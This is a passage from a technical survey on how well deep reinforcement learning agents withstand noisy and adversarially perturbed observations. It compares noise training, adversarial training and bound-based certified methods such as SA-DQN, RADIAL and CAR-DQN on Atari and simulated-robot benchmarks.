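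This ratio shows a limit of noise training. If 16 pixels always brighten together, the network can read the same information from any one of them. Placing a weight of 1 on one pixel gives ‖w‖ = 1, while placing 1/16 on each gives the same Q-value on clean screens with ‖w‖ = 1/4. Noise partly averages out across the 16 pixels, so the penalty σ²‖∇Q‖² favours the second network, and an ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation four times as large against it. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 in both cases, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs the same size of perturbation against either network. Noise training helps against both attackers when it removes weight from pixels that carry no useful information.

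Reducing the flip rate further increases the distance only slowly. The table assumes a linear gap and σ = 0.005.

| Actions flipped by noise | ℓ2 distance to a flip |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0064 |
| 1% | 0.0116 |
| 0.1% | 0.0155 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0238 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0300 |

For the distance to reach 0.66, the flip rate would have to be below 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰, which no test could measure.

An attacker doesn't need full control over the direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed an attacker who can search only a random subspace with k of the d dimensions. The perturbation then has to be about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. With 1% of the dimensions, this factor is 10, so the attacker in the Pong example needs a perturbation of length about 0.12. For a single random direction, k = 1 and the factor is about √d,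 or 168.

### How well the linear picture fits

These results come from research on image classifiers, but an agent that picks one of several actions also classifies its observations. Unlike a changed label, which is usually an error, a changed action may do no harm. For example, when the ball in Pong is far away, several actions may be almost equally good, so noise can frequently change the agent's choice without lowering the score.

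For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √d relation still holds approximately if the curvature is small enough. For a random direction, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5d times the distance r. In the Pong example, this minimum radius is about 1,600, while the distance between an entirely black input and an entirely white one is 168, so the boundary would have to be almost flat across the whole space of possible screens. But they found that their estimates were accurate for several deep networks, so the relation seems to hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

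Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the linear formula on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which noise caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. The formula predicts that this error lies at a distance of 2.33σ. Most of the measured distances were close to the prediction, for both ordinary and noise-trained networks. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Training on noise increased both the tolerance to noise and the distance to the nearest error, but it affected tolerance more, while adversarial training affected distance more.

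The agreement is impressive, but it concerns typical images, because each plotted point was a median over 50 images and so hides exceptions. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network classify 0.1% of the copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle, which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. An agent with several actions has the same weakness, because the rate at which noise causes one wrong action is a poor guide to how close the others are.

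Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the network. If noise around s causes errors with probability p below one half, at least half of the noisy observations lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. For the agent with a 1% flip rate, at least half of the noisy observations are therefore within 0.0116 of an observation that would change its action. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance, so an absence of errors under noise does not prove that dangerous perturbations are far away. The limit also applies to distances from the noisy observations, not from s itself.

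Robustness to attack does not always bring robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was adversarially trained to resist small ℓ∞ perturbations. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. The classifier apparently resisted the attacks by applying a brightness threshold to each pixel, which made it highly nonlinear.

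Later studies differ on how much noise training helps. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks with uniform instead of Gaussian noise to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Averaged over nine pairs, their attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified test images without training noise, 94% with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and 93% with noise of up to 0.5. At the highest noise level, accuracy dropped from 93% to 89%. They conclude that noise training does little against attacks. But they counted every successful attack up to an ℓ2 length of 5, while successful attacks on the networks trained without noise averaged about 0.9. A network could become much harder to fool with small perturbations and still do badly on this measure. The average length of a successful attack seemed to rise with the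 training noise, but they caution that this may only reflect the drop in accuracy, which removes the images nearest the boundary from the count.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports a much larger benefit on an artificial visual task designed to approximate training on unlimited data. Restricting the attacker to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, where mistakes are understandable. A game simulator can also produce a lot of new data, so agents might benefit more than classifiers trained on a fixed set of images. This is a guess, and Atari screens differ from the artificial task in many other ways.

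### An error that noise cannot find

The linear formula often works, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. A network can perform well on every noisy observation and still fail under a tiny adversarial perturbation.

Gaussian noise vectors in many dimensions have almost constant length. For the Pong input with σ = 0.005, the length averages 0.84 with a standard deviation of only 0.0035, and the probability that it is below 0.8 is less than 10⁻²⁸. The noisy copies of s therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and the agent never trains on anything inside that shell. Noisy copies of other states don't fill the space inside the shell either, because their noise is almost perpendicular to the line between the original state and s, so they normally end up even farther from s than the original state was.

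Now choose any direction u of length 1, and suppose the gap between the agent's two best actions is

gap(s + δ) = 1 − 100·(u·δ)·c(‖δ‖),

where c equals 1 up to a length of 0.7, falls steadily to 0 at a length of 0.8, and remains 0 beyond that. At s the gap is 1, and the agent takes the right action. On practically every noisy copy the gap is also 1, because c is 0 there. But a perturbation of length 0.011 along u makes the gap −0.1 and changes the action. The gradient at s is −100u, so a single gradient step finds the harmful direction.

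If the gap were linear everywhere with this gradient, it would flip under 2.3% of the noise draws, and a test would detect that. Here the test finds no flips, although the nearest one is only 0.01 away. The regularisation formula also fails. If this gradient belongs to the Q-value being trained, the formula gives a penalty of σ² × 100² = 0.25, but the actual loss on noisy copies does not increase at all. The Taylor expansion is accurate only if the Q-function is close to quadratic over the distance the noise covers, and that distance is large even when the noise per pixel is small, because the noise adds up across pixels.

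Ford and colleagues varied σ during training, drawing it at random between 0 and a maximum, which puts observations at every distance from s. This would expose the error above but not every error of this type. Perturbations at an angle of less than 84 degrees to u would fill almost half of the space in three dimensions, but in 28,224 dimensions a Gaussian vector of any σ falls among them with a probability below 10⁻⁶¹. A network could err throughout this cone, except very close to s, and noise would almost certainly never reveal it. If the tip of the cone lies just behind s, the gradient at s still points into the cone.

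Both examples are artificial, and there is no evidence that training produces these exact shapes. But a large enough neural network can approximate a continuous function like the first one, and that function has the same loss on noisy observations as a harmless network with a constant gap. Low loss under noise is therefore not enough to prove that an agent is safe.

### What a low error rate under noise proves

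Suppose someone tests a trained agent at one state with 10,000 fresh noise draws and the action never changes. With 95% confidence, the probability of a flip at this state and this σ is below 0.03%. If the gap were known to be linear, the nearest flip would be at least 3.4σ away, or 0.017 at σ = 0.005. Without that knowledge, the test gives no minimum distance.

Sutton and colleagues define two kinds of stability. A classifier is ε-stable at a point if no perturbation of length up to ε changes its output. It is ε-stable with confidence υ if a random perturbation from a stated distribution leaves the output unchanged with probability at least υ. Noise tests measure only the second property. The two can differ most at points with a clear margin to the decision boundary, because random noise rarely crosses it. At a distance of 4σ from a flat boundary, noise crosses about once in 32,000 draws,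 so a test of 10,000 draws will usually show no change in output, just as it would at 100σ.

Sampling error also affects estimates of total reward. Steps within an episode are not independent, because one changed action alters everything that follows, so the tester has to treat each episode as a single sample. For 100 independent Pong episodes under noise, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the scores have known limits (here ±21), gives a 95% lower bound on the expected score about 5 points below the observed average. With 10,000 episodes, the bound is about half a point below the average. It is a guarantee for an agent whose sensors have exactly this kind of noise.

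Good results during training are weaker evidence than such a test. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images, but only 77.5% on new images with the same level of noise. An agent that reuses stored noise draws could also perform better in training than on new noisy observations.

The guarantee doesn't extend to other disturbances, even mild ones. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on images with severe Gaussian noise. JPEG compression changed the same noisy images in ways a person could hardly see, but lowered the network's accuracy to 10%. On CIFAR-10, training with σ = 0.1 reduced accuracy from 86% to 19% on images with the most severe contrast change. A noise-trained agent might therefore work with a grainy camera but fail when the lighting changes.

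Training with noise does not guarantee which action the agent takes at a perturbed observation, or that its reward under attack will exceed the lowest score the game allows. This holds for any perturbation size above zero and any amount of training. Proving a guarantee requires either more information about the network, such as computed bounds on its Q-values over every permitted perturbation, or a change in how the agent acts. One such change is to average the Q-values over fresh noise at each decision, which can remove error regions too small for noise to find because they contribute almost nothing to the average.

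## Training against worst-case perturbations, with computed bounds

Random noise almost never points in the direction that would mislead the network. Adversarial training therefore uses an attack such as FGSM or PGD to compute a perturbation against the current network, and trains on that perturbation instead of the random noise in the DQN algorithm.

### Training on attacked observations

Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents on four Atari games while attacking half of the frames, then tested them with 10-step PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 1/255. On Pong, the score without an attack dropped from 21.0 to 10.1, and the attack still reduced it to −21, the lowest possible. On RoadRunner, an ordinary DQN earns about 45,500 without an attack, while the adversarially trained agent earned 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one. PPO did even worse on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its reward without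 an attack was 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 when they attacked half of the training steps, and 6 when they attacked all.

Image classifiers cope better with this kind of training, probably because an attacked picture of a 7 is still a 7, so its label is still correct. An agent has no labels and learns from the results of its own actions. While the attack misleads it, it plays badly and fills its memory with examples of bad play. The attack also changes whenever the agent's weights change, so the problem it is learning to solve keeps changing during training.

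One remedy is to train the agent against a better attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposes ATLA, which trains the attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the negative of the first agent's. The two agents take turns learning. This attacker can plan ahead, for example by steering the first agent towards a state from which it can't recover, whereas PGD only looks for the worst perturbation at the current step. ATLA still trains on examples of attacks, so it gives no guarantee against attackers not used in training.

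### The best policy under attack

The state-adversarial Markov decision process describes the attacker as a rule ν that replaces each true state s with some ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest such attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) · E[ R + γV(s′) ].

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, except that the attacker picks the observation the agent acts on. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the correct values, much as in an ordinary decision problem.

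Finding the best policy is harder, as their toy problem with three states and two actions shows. Action 2 earns 1 in state S1, action 1 earns 1 in S2 and S3, and the other action in each state earns 0. The attacker can show S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. An agent that always picks the right action for the state it sees then earns nothing, while an agent that flips a coin earns 1/2 per step on average. So the best policy without an attacker can be the worst with one, and a random policy can beat a deterministic one. In some problems no single policy is best from every starting state.

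They do prove a limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If D is the largest such distance that any permitted perturbation can cause, the attacker cannot lower the value of any state by more than αD, where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest possible reward at one step, in absolute value).

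With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. Two values can then differ by at most 200, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a DQN, which always takes its top action, D is either 0 or 1. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to keep actions stable during training.

### The penalty and its inner maximum

For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues add the following penalty at each sampled state s, where a\* is the action the agent prefers at s and c is a small positive constant:

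max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }.

The expression in square brackets is positive if another action has a higher value than a\* at the perturbed observation ŝ. Training lowers its maximum until a\* leads by at least c throughout B(s), after which the penalty stops changing. Unlike the penalty from Gaussian noise, this penalty acts directly on the gap between action values at the worst point in B(s). It could therefore remove an error region that random noise would never reach, but only if the training procedure can find the maximum. The agent trained with this penalty is called SA-DQN.

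PGD can search for the worst perturbation in B(s), but it may find one milder than the true worst case, so training with PGD tends to underestimate the penalty. The alternative is convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on the penalty over all of B(s). Training then lowers this bound. If the bound falls below zero, no permitted perturbation can change the action at s.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the same games at 1/255. On RoadRunner, the SA-DQN trained with PGD scored 20,402 under attack, and the one trained with relaxation scored 44,732. On Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road, the scores were 23.7 and 30.0. However, the relaxation-trained agent scored only 30.0 on Freeway without an attack, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary DQN.

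PPO needs a different penalty because its actions are continuous. Zhang and colleagues penalise the largest shift in the average action that a perturbation can cause. When the perturbed observation ŝ equals the clean observation s, both the shift and its gradient are zero, so an ordinary gradient search that starts there never moves. They therefore use either relaxation or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step.

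### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of any method for finding such limits. It starts with an interval for each input, from ε below the observed value to ε above, and works out an interval for every value the network computes, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the centre of the new interval is the sum evaluated at the centres of the input intervals, and its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on both ends of the interval, so −0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0 to 0.3.

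Suppose an agent observes x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2 and computes two Q-values through one hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)  
Q(up) = h₁ + h₂  
Q(down) = h₂

| | No perturbation | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
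| Q(up) | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Q(down) | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05, the lowest possible value of "up" is 0.5 and the highest possible value of "down" is 0.4. This proves that the agent moves up under every perturbation of that size. At ε = 0.1 the two intervals overlap, so IBP can't prove which action the agent will choose.

In fact "up" is still safe at ε = 0.1, because the gap between the two Q-values is h₁, which is at least 0.2. IBP cannot show this because it uses h₂ = 0.1 for the lower end of Q(up) and h₂ = 0.5 for the upper end of Q(down), although h₂ has the same value in both. The interval for Q(up) is also twice as wide as the true range, since h₁ + h₂ simplifies to 2x₁ − 0.5, which ranges only from 0.5 to 0.9. If each of five layers doubled the width, the final interval would be 32 times too wide.

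Other relaxations carry linear formulas through the network instead of intervals. In the example, the formula for the gap is x₁ − x₂, which gives the correct minimum of 0.2. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, these methods enclose its output between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again. Finding exact bounds is NP-complete and therefore usually impractical for large networks, as Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

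### RADIAL and the overlap between actions

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use IBP inside the training loss. Their method, RADIAL, mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one, and a weight κ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_adversarial.

For a DQN, L_adversarial looks at the action a that the agent took and compares it with each other action y. It multiplies two quantities and adds up the products:

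difference = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))  
overlap = max(0, upper limit of Q(y) − lower limit of Q(a) + ½ · difference).

In the worked example, with a = up, the difference is 0.4. At ε = 0.1, the overlap is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the loss is 0.16. At ε = 0.05, the overlap is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the loss is 0.04. The action is already safe at ε = 0.05, but the loss is still positive because RADIAL also requires a margin of half the difference.

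Multiplying by the difference reduces the penalty for overlaps between actions that are about equally good. SA-DQN instead trains for the same lead c in every state, even when the choice of action hardly matters. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried minimising a strict upper limit on the ordinary loss under attack, but the overlap version worked better for DQN. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), which builds on RADIAL, uses the overlap version for the same reason. PPO with continuous actions has no separate output for each action to compare, so RADIAL uses the strict upper limit there.

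### CARRL changes the choice of action

Everett and colleagues' method, CARRL, uses an already trained network without changing it. For each action, it computes a lower limit on the Q-value over all states within ε of the observation, then takes the action with the highest limit. If one action has a Q-value of 1.0 and a lower limit of 0.2, and another has a Q-value of 0.8 and a lower limit of 0.6, CARRL takes the second, whereas an ordinary DQN takes the first. In their collision-avoidance task, the agent therefore steers around every position where the obstacle might be. CARRL also allows a separate ε for each input, which suits observations that mix positions, angles and speeds.

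If the true state lies within ε of the observation, the network's Q-value for the chosen action at the true state is guaranteed to be at least the computed lower bound. This Q-value is an estimate, so the actual reward can be lower than the bound if the estimate is too high.

In an earlier test on CartPole, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that noise of size 0.25 on all observations reduced a DQN's reward from 199 to 141, out of a maximum of 200. CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised the reward to 180. Much of the noise was larger than ε, so CARRL's guarantee did not apply and the gain is only empirical. The network had only four units in each of its two layers. Wu and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for low-dimensional problems, although Everett and colleagues also demonstrated it on Pong.

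### Which of these methods give a proof

| Method | What it changes | What it can prove about one decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian-augmented training | adds random noise in training | nothing |
| Adversarial training, ATLA | adds computed attacks in training | nothing |
| SA-DQN with PGD | penalises the worst perturbation found | rarely anything |
| SA-DQN with relaxation | penalises an upper limit on the harm | the action stays the same, if the limits separate |
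| RADIAL | penalises overlapping limits | the action stays the same, if the limits separate |
| CARRL | chooses by the lower limits | the Q-value is at least the computed limit |

One can compute interval bounds for any network, including one trained with Gaussian noise, but they are too wide to be useful unless training has kept them narrow. Zhang and colleagues used these bounds to measure the action certification rate, the share of actions during play that can be proved safe at a perturbation size of 1/255. The rate was zero on all four games for ordinary DQN, adversarial training and SA-DQN with PGD. SA-DQN with PGD still scored a perfect 21 on Pong under attack, so an agent with a rate of zero can still withstand an attack. For SA-DQN with relaxation, the rate was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner.

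Even with bound-based training, each proof covers only the observation it was computed for, so the agent has to compute the bounds again for every new observation. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" because the training gives no certificates on unseen data.

### Unchanged actions and reward

If the bounds prove that no allowed perturbation can change any of the agent's actions during an episode, the attacked episode is identical to the clean one and earns the same reward. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to guarantee the reward on Pong. The argument fails if even one action lacks this proof, because a different action leads to states the clean episode never visited.

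Requiring that no action ever changes is too strict if the goal is to preserve reward, because many changes are harmless. The RADIAL agent for Pong had an action certification rate of only about 90% but kept a score of 21 against every attack at 1/255.

The certification rate is also too weak a measure. An agent that always takes the same action has a rate of 100%, however badly it plays. One version of RADIAL, trained on the strict upper limit, came close to this on Freeway. Its rate was 100%, but it scored 21.75 both without an attack and under PGD at up to 5/255. An ordinary DQN scores 34 without an attack. Even a rate of 99% leaves 20 steps of a 2,000-step episode open to attack, and one wrong action at the start may ruin the rest of the episode.

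Oikarinen and colleagues propose to measure the reward instead. Their greedy worst-case reward comes from playing an episode as follows:

1. Compute the lower and upper limits for every action at the current state.
2. List every action whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. These are the actions an attacker might be able to cause.
3. Take the listed action that the network itself rates lowest.
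4. Add the reward, move to the next state and repeat.

Finding the true worst case would require trying every possible sequence of listed actions. With two possible actions at each of 80 steps, that is about 10²⁴ episodes, while the greedy version needs one. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN earned 44,300 under PGD at 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. RADIAL earned 44,445 under PGD and 45,770 on the greedy measure.

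The measure is an estimate and can err in either direction. It can be too optimistic, since the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest total reward. It can also be too pessimistic when the limits are loose. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, the greedy procedure would take "down", an action no attacker could cause. So a score of 0 might come from a real weakness that PGD missed or from loose limits.

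### The costs

Gaussian-augmented training adds little computation beyond drawing random numbers, whereas worst-case training has to solve or bound a maximisation for every sampled state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took about 27 hours for SA-DQN and 12 for RADIAL on the same graphics card, both starting from an agent that had already learned the game. For PPO on a simulated robot, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that RADIAL, ATLA and the penalty of Zhang and colleagues each took about twice as long as ordinary training, and that a variant called PA-ATLA took nearly four times as long.

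High-dimensional observations cause problems for both interval bounds and ATLA. Each input adds to the width of the intervals, and ATLA's attacker has to output a change for every number in the observation, which means 28,224 outputs for a four-frame Pong input. PA-ATLA avoids this by having the attacker choose a harmful action and using FGSM to look for a perturbation that makes the agent take it.

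The designer also has to choose ε before training. A larger ε protects against more attacks, but it can put states that need different actions in the same set B(s), and the penalty then pushes the agent to treat them alike. A smaller ε gives no guarantee against larger perturbations. SA-DQN trained with relaxation at ε = 1/255 kept a perfect score on Pong under PGD at 3/255 but fell to −19.6 at 5/255. The norm also matters, since a proof for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 1/255 covers all ℓ2 perturbations only up to an ℓ2 length of 1/255.

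### Newer agents on Atari

WocaR (2022) trains an additional network to estimate the reward under attack. The network's target is r + γ · min Q(s′, a′), where the minimum covers only the actions an attacker could cause at s′ according to the computed bounds. The estimate therefore includes the later effects of a wrong action, which SA-DQN and RADIAL leave out.

Li and colleagues assume that a permitted perturbation never turns a state into one with a different optimal action, and prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack. Robustness would therefore not reduce clean reward. Zhang and colleagues' toy problem violates this assumption, but Li and colleagues argue that states that violate it are very rare in complex tasks. That is plausible at ε = 1/255, where the attacker can barely change where the ball appears in Pong, but becomes less plausible as ε grows.

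The CAR-DQN paper concludes that ordinary DQN training is fragile because it minimises an average error, which can be small even when the error at a few observations is huge. Training with Gaussian noise has the same weakness. CAR-DQN is instead trained to reduce the largest error within the permitted perturbations, giving the most weight to the samples where that error is greatest.

Li and colleagues trained or obtained agents for each method at 1/255 and attacked them with 10-step PGD and MinBest, another gradient attack. The table gives the lower of the two average rewards. All four agents used relaxation or interval bounds in training.

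| Game | Attack size | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 1/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | 5/255 | −19.6 | 4.9 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 1/255 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Freeway | 5/255 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,312 | 1,347 |
| BankHeist | 5/255 | 1,030 | 733 | 1,041 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 1/255 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 47,526 |
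| RoadRunner | 5/255 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 6,538 | 15,592 |

At the size used in training, these attacks barely lower the scores of the four agents, while an ordinary DQN drops to the lowest score or close to it on every game. The certification rates support this result, with CAR-DQN above 97% on the first three games but only 76% on RoadRunner. At five times the training size, CAR-DQN leads on Pong and BankHeist, and RADIAL leads on RoadRunner despite losing half its reward.

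### Stronger tests on simulated robots

The evidence is less settled for continuous control, where researchers have tested agents against attackers that learn. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that early methods based on smooth policies did not hold up well against stronger attacks. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers with varied settings against each agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were often ineffective against another, so testing too few settings can make a vulnerable agent look robust.

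They also introduced Advis, a method that estimates the reward under attack from ordinary recorded episodes. For each step, Advis divides the worst-case probability of the action taken by its actual probability, then multiplies these ratios to get the episode's weight. If an episode consisted of three good actions and an attacker could lower the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.6, its weight would be (0.6/0.9)³, or about 0.3. Advis needs no second network or extra play, but these products can become extremely small or large, so it uses short stretches of each episode and raises ε gradually.

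The table compares the lowest average rewards in the two studies. Both used ℓ∞ perturbation sizes of 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

| Method (with PPO) | HalfCheetah: Li / Andam | Hopper: Li / Andam | Walker2d: Li / Andam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 1,443 / 3,796 | 1,286 / 1,129 | 997 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 1,327 / 4,028 | 993 / 859 | 426 / 543 |
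| WocaR | 2,270 / −89 | 1,171 / 596 | 1,064 / 185 |
| CAR-PPO (PGD) | 4,860 / not tested | 1,652 / not tested | 4,303 / not tested |
| Advis | not tested / 4,111 | not tested / 1,569 | not tested / 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR was the best of the three older methods in the first study and the worst in the second. The second study's larger set of attackers cannot fully explain this change, because RADIAL's score tripled. Andam and colleagues rewrote all the methods, tested WocaR without the extra smoothness penalty that earlier work had added, and found an error in the original SGLD code, which later projects had copied. They also chose each agent's final settings based on its results against the full set of attackers, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

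CAR-PPO has the highest figures in the table, but it has not been tested against the larger set of attackers. Against those attackers, Advis kept 86% of its clean reward on HalfCheetah, 60% on Hopper and 47% on Walker2d. Its clean reward on Hopper was 2,600, about a quarter less than the 3,555 earned by the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty.

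## How noise-trained agents perform under noise and under attack

Agents trained on noisy observations generally perform better under random noise than agents trained on clean ones, though the published comparisons cover few tasks. It is much less certain how well they resist deliberate attacks.

### Test noise that matches the training noise

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah with either clean observations or observations disturbed by Gaussian noise, then tested both groups with noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Reward fell as the noise increased in both cases, but it fell faster for the agents trained on clean observations. The paper gives these results only as curves, so readers can judge the size of the benefit only roughly.

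Noise training did not bring the reward back to the level of an agent with clean sensors. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because noise hides information that training cannot fully recover. Gu and colleagues also tested a version of HalfCheetah in which two agents each control part of the body. Both algorithms earned less when noise disturbed the observations throughout, and the loss was smaller when the noise affected only some of the agents.

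Rodić compared PPO with and without training noise on CartPole and on the driving simulation Highway. The study used five training runs for each type of agent and 100 test episodes at each noise level from 0 to 0.5. On Highway, ordinary PPO's return fell from about 30 without noise to about 10 at σ = 0.5, while the noise-trained agent still earned more than 18. Giving PPO memory instead of training noise raised its return at that level by 3.6, less than half the gain from training noise.

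The CartPole results are harder to interpret. The strongest noise, σ = 0.5, is a severe test because the noise on the pole's angle is more than twice the angle at which the episode ends. The noise-trained agent kept a larger share of its return than ordinary PPO across the whole range of noise levels, but the two agents with memory held up better at high noise. Rodić concludes that the gains from noise training are statistically significant at every noise level, but the t-tests in the results section compare ordinary PPO only with the recurrent agent trained without noise.

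### Stronger noise, and no noise at all

The Highway result also shows that the benefit can persist when the test noise is stronger than the training noise. The thesis gives two conflicting values for σ_train, 0.1 and 0.2, so the strongest test noise was either 5 or 2.5 times the training noise.

A mismatch in the other direction can be costly. Khraishi and Okhrati, who tested their agents only on clean observations, show what happens when an agent trains with a disturbance and then acts without it. Besides adding Gaussian or uniform noise, they tried four other ways of altering what the agent observes:

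- multiplying each observation by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2
- replacing it with the average of the current and the previous observation
- replacing it with the previous observation
- setting randomly chosen readings to zero (by their definition, nine in ten of them)

The table gives average returns over five runs for SAC, with the disturbance present at every training step and absent in the test.

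| Disturbance in training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9,515 | 2,928 | 4,072 | 4,767 |
| random factor, 0.8 to 1.2 | 4,129 | 2,814 | 5,282 | 4,786 |
| average with previous observation | 2,745 | 2,640 | 5,242 | 4,829 |
| previous observation only | −363 | 73 | 113 | 7 |
| most readings set to zero | 742 | 497 | 625 | 450 |

Multiplying observations by a random factor reduced the HalfCheetah agent's return by more than half but did not reduce the Walker2d agent's. The agents that had always received the previous observation failed on all four tasks when they received current ones. They may have learned to correct for a one-step delay and kept correcting after it was removed, or they may never have learned the task. Testing them again with the delay still in place would distinguish between these explanations.

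### Bias, dropout and correlated noise

Real sensors rarely produce independent Gaussian errors. A miscalibrated sensor has a bias, which shifts every reading the same way. A loose connection causes dropout, where readings go missing. A change in lighting affects every pixel in a camera image at once, and drift makes each error resemble the one before it.

The earlier example of 16 pixels that always brighten together shows which of these errors noise training should help with. Training noise favours a network that weights each pixel by 1/16 over one that gives a single pixel a weight of 1. The table compares how the two networks respond to different disturbances of similar size when all the pixels equal 1. "Spread" means standard deviation.

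| Disturbance | Effect with one pixel | Effect with 16 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| independent Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | spread of 0.1 | spread of 0.025 |
| the same Gaussian draw on every pixel, σ = 0.1 | spread of 0.1 | spread of 0.1 |
| bias of 0.1 on every pixel | shift of 0.1 | shift of 0.1 |
| each pixel turns black with probability 10% | average drop of 0.1, spread of 0.3 | average drop of 0.1, spread of 0.075 |

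Using all 16 pixels reduces the effect of independent noise by a factor of four. It also makes the effect of random dropout less variable, although the average drop remains. It does not reduce the effect of a bias or a shared error. This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' finding that training image classifiers on Gaussian noise sharply reduced their accuracy on images with changed contrast.

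A constant bias can do more damage than random noise of the same size because it never averages out. Suppose CartPole's angle sensor reads 0.05 radians too high. An agent that keeps the reported angle at zero holds the pole 0.05 radians off vertical, which requires accelerating the cart steadily at about 0.5 units per second squared. Unless the agent also reacts to the cart's position, the cart would pass the 2.4-unit limit after about three seconds, or 156 steps of a 500-step episode. Random noise with σ = 0.05 on the same sensor pushes the cart left about as often as right.

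Errors that persist over time cause similar trouble. Averaging 100 readings with independent errors reduces the noise by a factor of 10. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the 100 readings are worth about six independent ones, and averaging reduces the noise by a factor of only 2.4. An agent without memory also depends on errors changing quickly, because when they do, each wrong action tends to undo the one before.

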